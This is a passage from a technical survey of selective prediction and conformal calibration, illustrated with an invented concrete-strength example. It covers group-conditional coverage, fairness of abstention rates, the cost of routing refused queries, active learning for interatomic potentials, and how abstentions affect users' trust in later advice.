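SelPI has no finite-sample guarantee. Its loss only encourages 95% coverage, and on the concrete dataset its intervals covered 85% of the answered cases. Rubi and Katz leave a guarantee to future work, but calibrating on the accepted cases would provide one. The builder would train the network, set the gates' thresholds on the validation set, and then adjust L and U using the accepted cases from a third labelled set. The rank argument applies because the gates are fixed before the third set is used.

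### When a width limit is good enough

Rubi and Katz did not recalibrate either set of intervals on the answered cases. If a builder does, both rules reach the target coverage on average, and the gate's advantage in miss rate largely disappears. The remaining difference is how wide the intervals have to be, which the experiments did not measure. A width limit followed by recalibration is therefore a reasonable first choice for a builder with enough calibration data. A gate justifies its extra training only if it produces narrower intervals at the same answer rate.

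A width limit also suits a plant that refuses queries because it can't use wide intervals. If an interval of 20 to 50 MPa is too wide for an engineer to act on, the plant can reasonably refuse the query even if the interval almost certainly contains the true strength. The limit is harder to defend when refusals are meant to remove intervals that are likely to be wrong. The builder should then check on held-out cases whether wide intervals miss the true strength more often than narrow ones.

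### Queries unlike the calibration data

Calibration on accepted cases compares an accepted query with accepted calibration specimens, so it restores the guarantee only if both come from the same source. A quantile model made of decision trees gives the year-old specimen the same band as a 28-day specimen of the same mix. If that band is 6 MPa wide, the year-old specimen passes the 7 MPa limit and gets an interval calibrated entirely on younger concrete.

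Suppose the plant's model answers queries about 700 specimens, and its intervals contain the true value for 90% of the 600 familiar specimens and 40% of the 100 that are a year old. Overall coverage is then 580/700, or 83%. The plant needs a distance check as well as the width limit, and it should calibrate on the specimens that pass both.

SelPI's gates do not replace the distance check. For each table, Rubi and Katz picked the input that best tracked the errors and looked at the fifth of cases with the highest values of that input. The gate's refusal rate was 19 percentage points higher there, while the width limit's was 5 points higher. But Rubi and Katz used the errors to pick the input, and the random splits put similar cases in the training data. A gate trained on young concrete extrapolates beyond 28 days, just as the interval does.

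An earlier system, in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, trains the refusal rule to avoid empty regions. Its loss includes the prediction loss for each answer and a fixed cost c for each refusal. It also includes a penalty of strength λ for accepting inputs anywhere in a chosen range, whether or not there are data there. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the best rule answers at x only if

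expected loss at x < c − λ/p(x),

where p(x) is the density of the training data. The system therefore demands more accuracy where data are scarce and refuses where there are none. For concrete, the builder would generate random recipes with ages up to a year and penalise the model for accepting them, which requires no strength measurements. A real network only approximates this rule, so the builder still has to measure interval coverage on accepted held-out cases.

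If the mix of queries has changed but the calibration set still contains every kind of specimen, the builder can combine acceptance with density-ratio weights, leaving the accepted specimens' weights unchanged. Infinite intervals always contain the true value, so they can offset misses by finite intervals in the overall coverage rate. To prevent this, the builder can refuse in advance any query whose weight exceeds a fixed limit. Every answered query then gets a finite 90% interval, provided the accepted calibration weights add up to at least nine times that limit.

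## Interval coverage and refusal rates across groups

Calibrating on the accepted cases gives 90% interval coverage on the answered queries, but only on average. Say 80% of the concrete plant's specimens contain new gravel and 20% contain recycled aggregate, which is crushed old concrete. If the intervals contain the true strength for 95% of the new-gravel specimens and 70% of the recycled ones, overall interval coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A test on all the specimens together finds nothing wrong, while a customer who buys only recycled concrete gets intervals that miss three times in ten. (The engineering benchmark showed the same pattern under soft shift.)

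### Calibrating each group separately

The standard repair is Mondrian conformal prediction, whose name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate rectangles:

1. Divide the calibration set into groups that do not overlap, using information that is also available for new queries.
2. Run the usual split conformal calibration within each group, with n counting only that group's calibration cases.
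3. Apply the resulting margin to every new query from the same group.

In the example, the shared margin of 6 MPa might become 4.0 MPa for new-gravel specimens and 11.4 MPa for recycled ones.

Group coverage is now at least 1−α in every group, because the rank argument applies to each group on its own.

Each group needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% one, because the position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ must not exceed n. Calibrating the two ends of a 90% interval separately, with a 5% miss rate allowed at each end, also requires at least 19 cases per group.

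These minimums guarantee a finite interval but not a reliable one. With nine cases, the margin is the largest of the nine errors. Coverage varies across calibration sets of this size with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for sets of 99 cases. With nine cases, coverage also has a 13% chance of being below 80%. If the model refuses some queries, only accepted calibration cases count towards the minimum, so a group in which the model answers 35% of queries needs about 26 calibration cases for nine to be accepted.

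### Groups that are too small

A builder with five recycled specimens can refuse every recycled query, pool the specimens with another group, or widen the interval. With only five specimens, the formula gives an interval of unlimited width, so refusal follows directly. Refusing is the safe choice if the plant can test the specimens that the model refuses to predict.

Pooling the two groups makes the interval finite again, but the coverage guarantee then holds only for the merged group as a whole. Pooling works well when the two groups have similar errors, but five specimens are hardly enough to show that they do.

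To widen the interval for a small group, builders usually use the largest margin found in any comparable group. This is a judgement and doesn't guarantee coverage, because the small group's errors could be larger still. Builders can also state a lower coverage rate. The largest of five errors has a 5/6 probability of being at least as large as a new one, so it supports an 83% interval.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of pooling to refusal thresholds. The groups form a tree, from all questions down to subjects and levels of difficulty. Each group with at least 30 calibration cases can get its own confidence threshold, chosen so that an upper bound on the group's error rate is at most 10%. If the narrowest group has no valid threshold, or its threshold rejects the question,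 the system tries the next broader group.

Thirty cases are barely enough for such a bound, because certifying an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence takes 29 answers even with no errors, and 44 if the builder divides the 5% among five groups. On school science questions, using the method instead of a single threshold cut the answer rate from 84.9% to 47.8% for one language model and from 69.5% to 47.5% for another. Only about 2% of the remaining answers were wrong, so the method refused far more questions than the 10% error limit required. The difficulty groups came from the models' own confidence scores, so these figures may not carry over to groups defined in other ways.

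### Equalised coverage in medical data

The best-known study of group calibration for numerical intervals is *With Malice Toward None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019). It used a 2016 American survey of 15,656 people to predict each person's use of medical care from 139 features such as age, health and insurance. Medical care use was measured as the logarithm of one plus a score that counts visits to doctors and hospitals. The two groups were 9,640 people recorded as non-white and 6,016 recorded as white.

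They trained neural networks and calibrated 90% intervals in three ways: with all groups pooled, separately for each group using one model trained on all groups, and separately for each group using a model trained only on that group. The table shows averages over 40 random splits. "Constant margin" means split conformal prediction around a single estimate, and CQR is conformalised quantile regression.

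| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Width, non-white | Width, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant margin, calibrated together | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Constant margin, by group, joint training | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Constant margin, by group, separate training | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.76 | 3.18 |
| CQR, calibrated together | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| CQR, by group, joint training | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |
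| CQR, by group, separate training | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.57 | 3.20 |

When every interval had the same width, coverage differed by five points between the groups, and group calibration removed that gap. CQR had almost no gap to begin with because its intervals were wider where outcomes varied more. But CQR doesn't guarantee coverage within each group, so another dataset could show a larger gap.

With CQR, joint training gave narrower intervals than separate training, by 1.5% for the non-white group and 3% for the white group. A model trained on one group has fewer cases to learn from. The builder can therefore train on everyone and use the groups only for calibration.

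Interval widths still differed between groups when coverage was equal. On this logarithmic scale, after adding one to each score, the top of the interval is about 22 times the bottom at a width of 3.10 and about 12.5 times the bottom at a width of 2.53.

### Overlapping groups

A specimen can belong to more than one group, for example if it contains recycled aggregate and was cast in winter. Mondrian calibration would treat each combination of attributes as a separate group. Five yes-or-no attributes already make 32 groups, so a calibration set of 999 specimens would have an average of about 31 per group, and far fewer in the rare ones.

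Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid splitting the data by making the margin a sum of contributions. The margin might be 5 MPa for every specimen, plus 3 MPa for recycled aggregate and 2 MPa for winter casting, so a specimen with both gets 10 MPa. They fit the contributions by quantile regression on the calibration scores, using the pinball loss at level 1−α.

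Each group's contribution can be adjusted separately, so the loss at the 90% level is smallest when 10% of the cases in every group fall outside their intervals, even if those cases also belong to other groups.

An ordinary regression on the calibration cases alone can still fall well short of the target. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the query in the regression and consider the values its unknown score could take, which plays the same role as the "+1" in split conformal prediction. Coverage in every listed group G is then at least 1−α and at most

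1 − α + (number of groups)/((n+1) × P(query in G)).

With three groups (all specimens, recycled, winter) and 999 calibration specimens, 20% of them recycled, coverage for recycled specimens can exceed the target by at most 1.5 points. With 99 calibration specimens, it can exceed the target by up to 15 points, so the upper limit is uninformative. The guarantee does not apply to specimens that are both recycled and cast in winter unless the builder lists that combination as a fourth group.

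The method solves a new regression for every query, whereas *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) solves one and reuses it. Its coverage error shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. A specimen can also belong partly to a group. If the plant did not record the aggregate but can estimate a 70% probability that it was recycled, the specimen counts as 0.7 of a member of the recycled-aggregate group. Groups may also depend on the outcome, so a builder could ask for 90% coverage among specimens that turn out weaker than 30 MPa, where a miss is most dangerous.

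### Why the groups cannot shrink to one specimen

An engineer would ideally want 90% coverage for specimens with the same recipe and age as the one in question. Gibbs and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Barber and others that no method can provide this exactly from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

The difficulty is clearest when inputs are measured on a continuous scale, because no calibration specimen then has exactly the query's inputs. The data therefore cannot rule out that the queried recipe behaves unlike its neighbours. To hold even in that case, an interval has to allow for any strength. One useless rule that meets the requirement is to randomly return an interval of unlimited width 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise.

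The result does not apply when the inputs take only a few values. If the plant made three recipes and tested them at two ages, each of the six combinations could be a Mondrian group. For continuous inputs, a builder can assume that similar recipes have similar errors, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Gibbs and colleagues show that exact coverage at every input is equivalent to correct average coverage under every possible reweighting of the inputs. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees correct average coverage under one weighting. Group calibration falls between these extremes, since listing groups extends the guarantee to a few more weightings. If the builder lists "older than 28 days" as a group, that group has no calibration cases, so the formula refuses the year-old specimen.

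### Thin groups in survey data

A group can be large enough for a finite interval but too small for group calibration to help much. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, used a Pew Research Center survey of 4,591 Americans to predict which of five answers each person gave about the expected impact of artificial intelligence. Their method produced a set of answers instead of an interval and aimed for 90% coverage. They formed 12 groups from race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases each, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits.

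For Rafe and Das's best model, boosted trees, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points with one threshold and 14.7 points with a threshold for each group. The sets also grew slightly, from 3.24 to 3.28 answers. Rafe and Das conclude that calibrating by group does not reliably fix uneven coverage when groups have few examples.

The results for individual groups are more favourable. Averaged over the 100 splits, group coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% with a single threshold, and from 89.7% to 93.5% with a separate threshold for each group. Coverage for Black respondents with a college degree, the worst-covered group under the single threshold, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. Group calibration therefore corrected the systematic shortfalls in coverage.

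The two measures disagree because the first includes chance variation within each split. The smallest group has about 32 test cases, so its measured coverage has a standard deviation of more than 5 points. With 12 groups of these sizes, chance would produce a gap of roughly 10 points even if every group's true coverage were 90%. Using a separate threshold for each group adds more variation, because a threshold set from 32 calibration cases gives coverage that varies by about another 5 points. This variation matters in practice because a builder calibrates only once. However, a smaller gap in one test is weak evidence that a method is fairer.

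Rafe and Das also tried a compromise that gave each group's own threshold a weight of n/(n+50) and the shared threshold the rest. The smallest group's own threshold had a weight of 39%, and the largest group's had 88%. The average gap was 13.3 points, practically the same as with one threshold, and the sets grew less. The compromise has no coverage guarantee, because a blended threshold no longer corresponds to a rank.

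### One refusal threshold, unequal results

Refusal rates can also differ across groups. A model's builder might use refusals to discriminate on purpose, but a threshold that ignores groups can have a similar effect by accident. If recycled mixes have larger predicted errors, a model that applies the same error limit to every mix will refuse more of the recycled ones.

Refusing some queries does not necessarily make the remaining answers better for every group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five image and text datasets on which neural networks tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Patients with this fluid often have a chest tube, so the network partly relies on tubes and does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other support device,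 and who may still need treatment.

On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the networks refused more. In the group with the lowest initial accuracy, the results varied:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy in that group fell.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered half the queries, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

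To explain this, Jones and colleagues define a prediction's margin as the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins near zero. In an invented example, two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.5 and −0.5. Without refusals, the model's accuracy is 93% in the first group and 31% in the second. If it refuses whenever its confidence is below 1, it answers 70% of cases in the first group with 99% accuracy, and 38% in the second with 18% accuracy. If the second group makes up 10% of cases, average accuracy rises from 87% to 95%.

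"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, refusing more queries raises a group's accuracy on the remaining ones if the model was right more than half the time on that group before any refusals, and lowers it otherwise. The paper's remedy is to train the model to minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With models trained this way, refusals improved accuracy in the worst group on every dataset. The method needs group labels during training, but not when the model is used.

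### When refusing raises a group's error in regression

Refusing uncertain queries can also make numerical predictions less accurate for one group. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted annual medical expenses for 1,000 patients, about a third of them men, and refused the queries with the largest predicted variance. As the model refused more queries, the mean squared error fell for women and rose for men.

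They reproduced the effect in a small simulation with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The average outcome is x₁ + x₂ for everyone. In the majority group, which makes up 90% of cases, the variance of the outcome is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂. In the minority group, the variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂), so it falls as x₂ rises.

A variance model without group as an input learns the mixture, 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.015, which is close to the majority's pattern. The table gives the variances at x₁ = 0.5.

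| x₂ | Predicted variance | Majority's true variance | Minority's true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With a limit of 0.1, the model answers at x₂ = 0 and refuses at x₂ = 1. For the minority group, it answers the queries with the largest errors and refuses those with the smallest.

Shah and colleagues propose a criterion, *monotonic selective risk*, which requires that tightening the limit never raise any group's mean squared error. They prove that either of two conditions guarantees this, provided the model's estimate and variance are the outcome's true mean and variance given the model's internal representation of the inputs. The first condition, *sufficiency*, is that group membership adds no information about the outcome once the representation is known. The second, *calibration for mean and variance*, is weaker and requires only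 that cases with the same representation have the same average outcome and the same variance in every group.

Under either condition, each group's expected squared error at a given representation equals the predicted variance. A tighter limit removes the cases with the largest predicted variances, so the expected squared error over the remaining cases falls in every group. In the simulation, a variance model that uses only x₁ has this effect, though the overall error is slightly larger.

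They propose two training penalties, one for each condition. Both add a separate predictor for each group on top of the shared representation, and penalise the representation when the predictor for a case's own group does better than the predictor for a randomly chosen group. The first penalty compares likelihoods under a normal distribution. The second does not assume normality and compares squared errors, for the mean and then for the variance.

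Across six comparisons on data about medical expenses, crime and children's test scores, the penalties reduced the area under the minority's error curve by 5% to 62%. On the crime data, however, the second penalty raised the area under the majority's curve by 37%. The largest improvement came from the medical data and is uncertain because that test set had only about 200 people.

These penalties suit cases in which the model is not allowed to use the group when it makes a prediction. The concrete plant has no such restriction, so it can record the type of aggregate and give it to the variance model as an input. Sufficiency then holds automatically, though the model still needs enough recycled specimens to estimate their variance.

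### What to equalise

Researchers disagree about which quantity should be equal across groups. Romano and colleagues propose interval coverage. Others propose interval width (or, in classification, the number of labels in the prediction set) or the refusal rate. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, cite work by Tasar on the "deferral gap", the difference between groups in how often the system passes a case to someone else. Salem and colleagues instead put the same limit on each group's error among answered queries.

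When one group is harder to predict, intervals of equal width cover fewer of its true values, so the model must give that group wider intervals to match the coverage of other groups. Refusals involve a similar tradeoff. If the model applies the same limit on expected error to every group, it refuses more queries from the harder group. If it refuses every group at the same rate, its answers for the harder group have larger errors.

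Averages can also mislead about which group is worse off. Suppose customer A sends 90% 7-day specimens and 10% 28-day specimens, and customer B sends the reverse. A's intervals are 8 MPa wide at 7 days and 14 MPa wide at 28 days, while B's are 7 MPa and 13 MPa. B's intervals are narrower at each age, but their average width is 12.4 MPa, compared with 8.6 MPa for A, because B sends more 28-day specimens.

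Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, describe this reversal as a form of Simpson's paradox and compare the groups again after weighting both towards a common mix of cases. They also address coverage gaps within groups, such as between men and women in the same occupation. Their method raises the scores of the better-covered subgroup and lowers those of the other, then recalibrates each group to keep its overall coverage guarantee. They developed it for classification, where raising a label's score makes the prediction set less likely to include that label.

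### An experiment with people

The most direct challenge to equal coverage is *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), by Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph, naming it from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a recorded voice. On each task, 50 people worked unaided as controls. Another 50 saw prediction sets made with one threshold, 50 saw sets made with a separate threshold for each group, and 50 saw sets from a method that fixes the average number of labels. All the sets had a 90% coverage target. Each person answered 50 questions after 20 practice questions.

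The benefit for each group of questions is the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. The last column is the largest benefit divided by the smallest, so 1 means every group gained equally.

| Task and groups | Thresholds | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in set size (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | One | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
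| | By group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | One | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | By group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | One | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | By group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

On every task, equalising coverage across groups made the benefits less equal. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size, because the method raises coverage in a hard group by adding labels, and a longer list helps people less. They recommend equalising either set sizes or the share of sets with a single label instead.

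The hypotheses were registered in advance and the three tasks agree, so the main finding is fairly convincing. The ratio is a rough measure, because it can never be below 1 and chance pushes it upwards, especially with four age groups. The evidence for equal set size as a remedy is weaker than the recommendation suggests. On the biographies, the method that fixes the average set size had a gap of only 0.01 labels between women and men, but its ratio was 1.34, as unequal as with group thresholds.

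Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the experiment, extended it by replacing the participants with a language model. They again found that equal set sizes were associated with equal benefits, while equal coverage often led to unequal benefits. The language model ranked the methods in the same order as the human participants, but this is only indirect evidence about how an engineer would use an interval.

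### The case for equal coverage

Romano and colleagues anticipated the complaint about unequal widths. They argue that a wider interval for one group shows that the model's predictions are less certain for that group, and that decision makers should see this uncertainty rather than have it hidden. Seeing it may prompt them to collect more data or to measure features that predict better for that group. Romano and colleagues consider treatment truly fair when intervals have equal coverage and equal width across groups, and they want to achieve this by improving the model.

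The argument is stronger for numerical intervals than for the tasks in the experiment. The participants used each set as a list of hints and had to pick one label, whereas an engineer compares the lower end of an interval with the strength the slab needs. If the plant narrowed the recycled specimens' intervals to match the others, more of them would lie entirely above that strength when the concrete was too weak. It is also false to label intervals 90% if they contain the true value only 70% of the time, and users cannot correct for the error unless someone tells them about it.

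Equal coverage is therefore the better requirement for the plant, with interval widths and answer rates reported for each group. The experiment is still a reason to measure how people use the intervals, because correct coverage in every group does not make the model equally useful to all groups.

### Two groups under four rules

In this invented example, the plant's two groups show how the quantities trade off. Prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 MPa for steady mixes and 8 MPa for erratic ones, and the model predicts both standard deviations correctly. Steady mixes make up 90% of the 800 new-gravel specimens and 35% of the 200 recycled ones. Each rule uses a constant margin within each group, and the rules that refuse queries calibrate it on the cases they accept.

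| Rule | Group | Interval coverage | Width (MPa) | Answer rate | Mean squared error of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin, no refusals | New gravel | 95% | 12.0 | 100% | 10 |
| | Recycled | 70% | 12.0 | 100% | 43 |
| Margin by group, no refusals | New gravel | 90% | 8.0 | 100% | 10 |
| | Recycled | 90% | 22.8 | 100% | 43 |
| Refuse above 5 MPa, margin by group | New gravel | 90% | 6.6 | 90% | 4 |
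| | Recycled | 90% | 6.6 | 35% | 4 |
| Equal answer rates, margin by group | New gravel | 90% | 6.6 | 79% | 4 |
| | Recycled | 90% | 21.4 | 79% | 37 |

The second rule equalises coverage between the groups but not within them. Among the new-gravel specimens, the 4.0 MPa margin contains the error for 95% of the steady mixes but only 38% of the erratic ones. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation before calibrating would fix this, if those predictions are accurate.

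Under the third rule, coverage, interval width and error are equal across the two groups, and only the refusal rates differ. The model refuses 130 of the 200 recycled specimens (65%) and 80 of the 800 others (10%), and the laboratory has to test these.

The fourth rule also answers 790 queries. To equalise the rates, it refuses 88 steady new-gravel specimens and answers 88 erratic recycled ones instead, so the laboratory tests specimens that the model predicts well. The third rule uses the laboratory better if every test costs the same, but under it a customer who buys only recycled concrete waits for a test on 65% of orders. Adding recycled specimens to the training set would lower that percentage if the errors are erratic because the model was trained on too few of those mixes, but not if they are erratic because the aggregate varies from load to load.

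## Handling refused queries and recalibrating in use

When the model refuses one specimen in five, the concrete plant still needs a strength for each of those specimens. Lawal and colleagues point out that refusing only passes the decision on, so operators need a plan for refused queries and should count refusals as an operating cost.

### Where a refused query can go

The quickest way to handle a refused query is to assume a conservative default. The plant could assume 20 MPa for any refused specimen, and the engineer would design a slab that is probably thicker than necessary. This is safe only if the refused specimens are at least that strong. The lowest recorded 28-day strength is a reasonable floor for year-old concrete of the same mix, because concrete normally keeps gaining strength, but it is little help in choosing a default for an untried recipe.

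An expert on old concrete may have information the model lacks, such as how the site crew cured the slab. The expert can also be wrong, so the plant should record the expert's estimates and check some of them.

A laboratory test removes most of the uncertainty and gives the builder a labelled case for the next training set, but it costs money and takes time. In some fields, a slow, trusted calculation can replace the test.

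### The total cost at two refusal rates

Suppose a laboratory test costs $100 and an answer wrong by more than 6 MPa costs $1,000 in repairs and delays. The table applies these invented costs to the 1,000 invented specimens used earlier to compare error limits.

| | Refuse 5% | Refuse 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 50 × $100 = $5,000 | 200 × $100 = $20,000 |
| Wrong answers | 73 × $1,000 = $73,000 | 23 × $1,000 = $23,000 |
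| Total | $78,000 | $43,000 |

Raising the refusal rate from 5% to 20% adds 150 tests and prevents 50 wrong answers, so it saves money whenever a wrong answer costs more than three tests. If a wrong answer cost only $200, refusing 5% of queries would cost $19,600, while refusing 20% would cost $24,600.

These totals don't include waiting time. If the plant receives 200 queries a day and the laboratory can test 30 specimens a day, a 20% refusal rate sends the laboratory 40 specimens a day, and the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 30 days, a newly refused specimen waits behind 300 others, or ten days' work. The plant then has to pay for more laboratory capacity, let the model answer more queries, or send the least critical ones to the default.

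The cost also depends on the queries. If 200 of the 1,000 specimens are a year old and the distance rule refuses them all, the plant tests 360 specimens and its total rises to about $54,000. If the model answered those 200 queries instead, and 60% of the answers were wrong by more than 6 MPa, as in the earlier example, the total would be about $154,000.

### A learned model that calls a slower one

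Materials scientists have automated the use of a slow calculation for refused queries. To simulate how atoms move, they need the forces on the atoms at every time step. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates these forces from quantum mechanics, accurately but slowly. A machine-learned interatomic potential approximates the DFT results with a small fraction of the computation.

*Accelerating crystal structure prediction by machine-learning interatomic potentials with active learning* (2018) describes a system that switches between density functional theory (DFT) and a learned potential. The software calculates an *extrapolation grade* for each arrangement of atoms. If the grade exceeds a threshold, the software runs DFT and adds the result to the training set. Otherwise it uses the learned potential.

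The software computes the grade from an "active set" of training arrangements, chosen to span as wide a range of features as possible. It writes the new arrangement's features as a weighted sum of the active set's features, and the grade is the largest absolute weight. For a straight-line model of concrete strength, the features are the number 1 and the age, and the active set would be one 7-day and one 28-day specimen.

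| Age of the new specimen | Weight on 7 days | Weight on 28 days | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 29 days | −0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 365 days | −16.05 | 17.05 | 17.05 |

Like leverage, this grade accepts the 18-day specimen, even though that specimen lies in a gap in the training data. Calculating the grade requires no DFT (*The MLIP package*, 2020), so the check takes little compute.

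According to Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, a grade above 1 indicates extrapolation, and a grade of about 10 or more is too extreme to trust even temporarily. Some systems use two thresholds. In *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024), the software selected structures with grades above 2.1 for DFT and stopped the run when a grade exceeded 10.

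Chepkasov and colleagues review a test on lithium hot enough to melt, run by Podryabinkin and Shapeev, who introduced the grade. With the grade, the simulation needed about 50 extra DFT calculations and never failed. When DFT ran every 100 steps instead, the simulation used 1,500 calculations and still failed, though ten times later than before. In a separate test, raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397 and hardly changed the typical force error. But the largest error rose, which matters if one bad force can ruin a simulation. Shapeev also co-wrote the review, so these are the developers' own results.

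The potential refuses fewer queries as it is trained on more DFT results. In the 2018 system, most DFT calls came early in the run. *Cepstral Analysis to accelerate Green-Kubo thermal conductivity calculations of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) reports the same pattern with a threshold on predicted uncertainty instead of the grade. Runs of 50,000 steps produced between 974 and 1,809 DFT results, or 2% to 4% of the steps. The concrete plant's model will refuse fewer queries over time only if its builders retrain it on the laboratory's results.

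### Setting the threshold by the error left behind

A threshold of 2 or 10 does not say how much error remains in the accepted predictions. Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, set it from an error budget instead. They train a small model to predict the potential's error from the positions of the atoms. For each of n calibration molecules, they then add up the true errors of the arrangements that would escape DFT at threshold λ, and cap the total L at a value B. They choose the largest λ for which

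(ΣL + B)/(n + 1) ≤ budget.

With 99 molecules, a cap B of 10 and a budget of 1, the losses may total at most 90. The extra B allows for the unseen molecule, like the "+1" in split conformal prediction. If the budget is below 0.1, no threshold that keeps any predictions can qualify, so every molecule goes to DFT.

If the calibration and new molecules are exchangeable, the expected capped error left in a new molecule stays within the budget, however bad the error predictor is. But a bad predictor sends more arrangements to DFT. With the budget set at 30% of the average error, Ryu and colleagues' predictor sent 7% and 14% fewer arrangements to DFT than methods based on disagreement between several potentials.

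They also found that replacing only some predictions with DFT results can make comparisons worse. If the potential overstates two energies by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct, but replacing only one of them makes the difference wrong. The concrete plant would have the same problem if it compared a laboratory strength for one mix with a model estimate for another.

Accepted answers also need checking. *Trust-Limited Machine-Learning-Accelerated Nudged Elastic Band Calculations for Small-Polaron Hopping in Rutile TiO2* (2026) used a Gaussian process in place of most DFT calculations to find an energy barrier. This reduced the DFT evaluations from 255 to 47, including 11 for a final verification, which was needed because the Gaussian process could converge on a path that failed the DFT test. In one case the remaining force was 0.221 eV/Å, more than four times the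 limit.

### How refusals affect trust in later answers

Refusals can change how users treat the answers they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered online experiment. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed data from 455, after excluding those who failed checks for bots, attention or understanding of the instructions.

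Each person made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, saw a message from an AI adviser and could then change their choice. Two options in each decision were good and the others clearly worse. In the refusal group, the message was "No advice available" for two randomly chosen decisions between the third and the sixth. The instructions had told this group that the adviser would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. The comparison group received advice every time, including two recommendations to take the other good option.

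Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people switched to the recommended option. Because the refusals were random and all the advice was sound, better advice could not explain a difference between the groups.

| Participants | Accepted, advice every time | Accepted, after some refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
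| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of refusals differed significantly between the two kinds of user (p = 0.016), but the decline among the less confident users was not significant on its own.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident users have their own opinion and must weigh every recommendation against it, so they have less to do when the model refuses. On a five-point scale, their reported burden was 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with refusals. Less confident users find the decision itself hard, and when the model refuses they must make it without advice. Their reported burden was 2.81 in both groups.

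The refusals seem to have preserved confident users' acceptance instead of raising it. Among those whose first choice was wrong, acceptance in the refusal group was 61% before the first refusal and 67% after it. In the comparison group, it fell from 57% to 41% between the same stages.

The evidence that mental effort caused the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Reduced burden accounted for an estimated 2.3 points of the confident users' 15-percentage-point increase, and participants reported it only after making their decisions. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and involved choices between options, not numerical intervals. Its refusals offered no next step, so it cannot show how a less confident engineer would react to a refusal that comes with a laboratory booking.

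A plant can still use the main result. It should measure acceptance separately for experienced and inexperienced engineers, because an average over both groups could hide opposite effects.

### A failure that the inputs did not reveal

Some answers that users accept will come from a model that has stopped working. Lawal and colleagues' air-quality data show this month by month. A low-cost device with five gas sensors stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. Models trained on the hours before December used the sensor signals, temperature and humidity to predict the analyser's carbon monoxide readings for the 2,573 usable hours that followed.

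The methods' interval coverage on earlier hours held out from training was 93% to 97%, close to the benchmark's 95% target. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 86% to 93% for conformalised quantile regression. Coverage dropped when the season changed and stayed lower, without a gradual decline that someone could have noticed as a trend. These monthly figures come from a single training run.

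A range check would have accepted nearly all these queries, since at most 1.6% of the later hours fell outside the training range on any one input. The weighted conformal method refused 68% of the later hours, so the combinations of inputs had changed. Winter conditions and ageing sensors had also changed which true reading a given signal corresponded to, but detecting that change required true readings.

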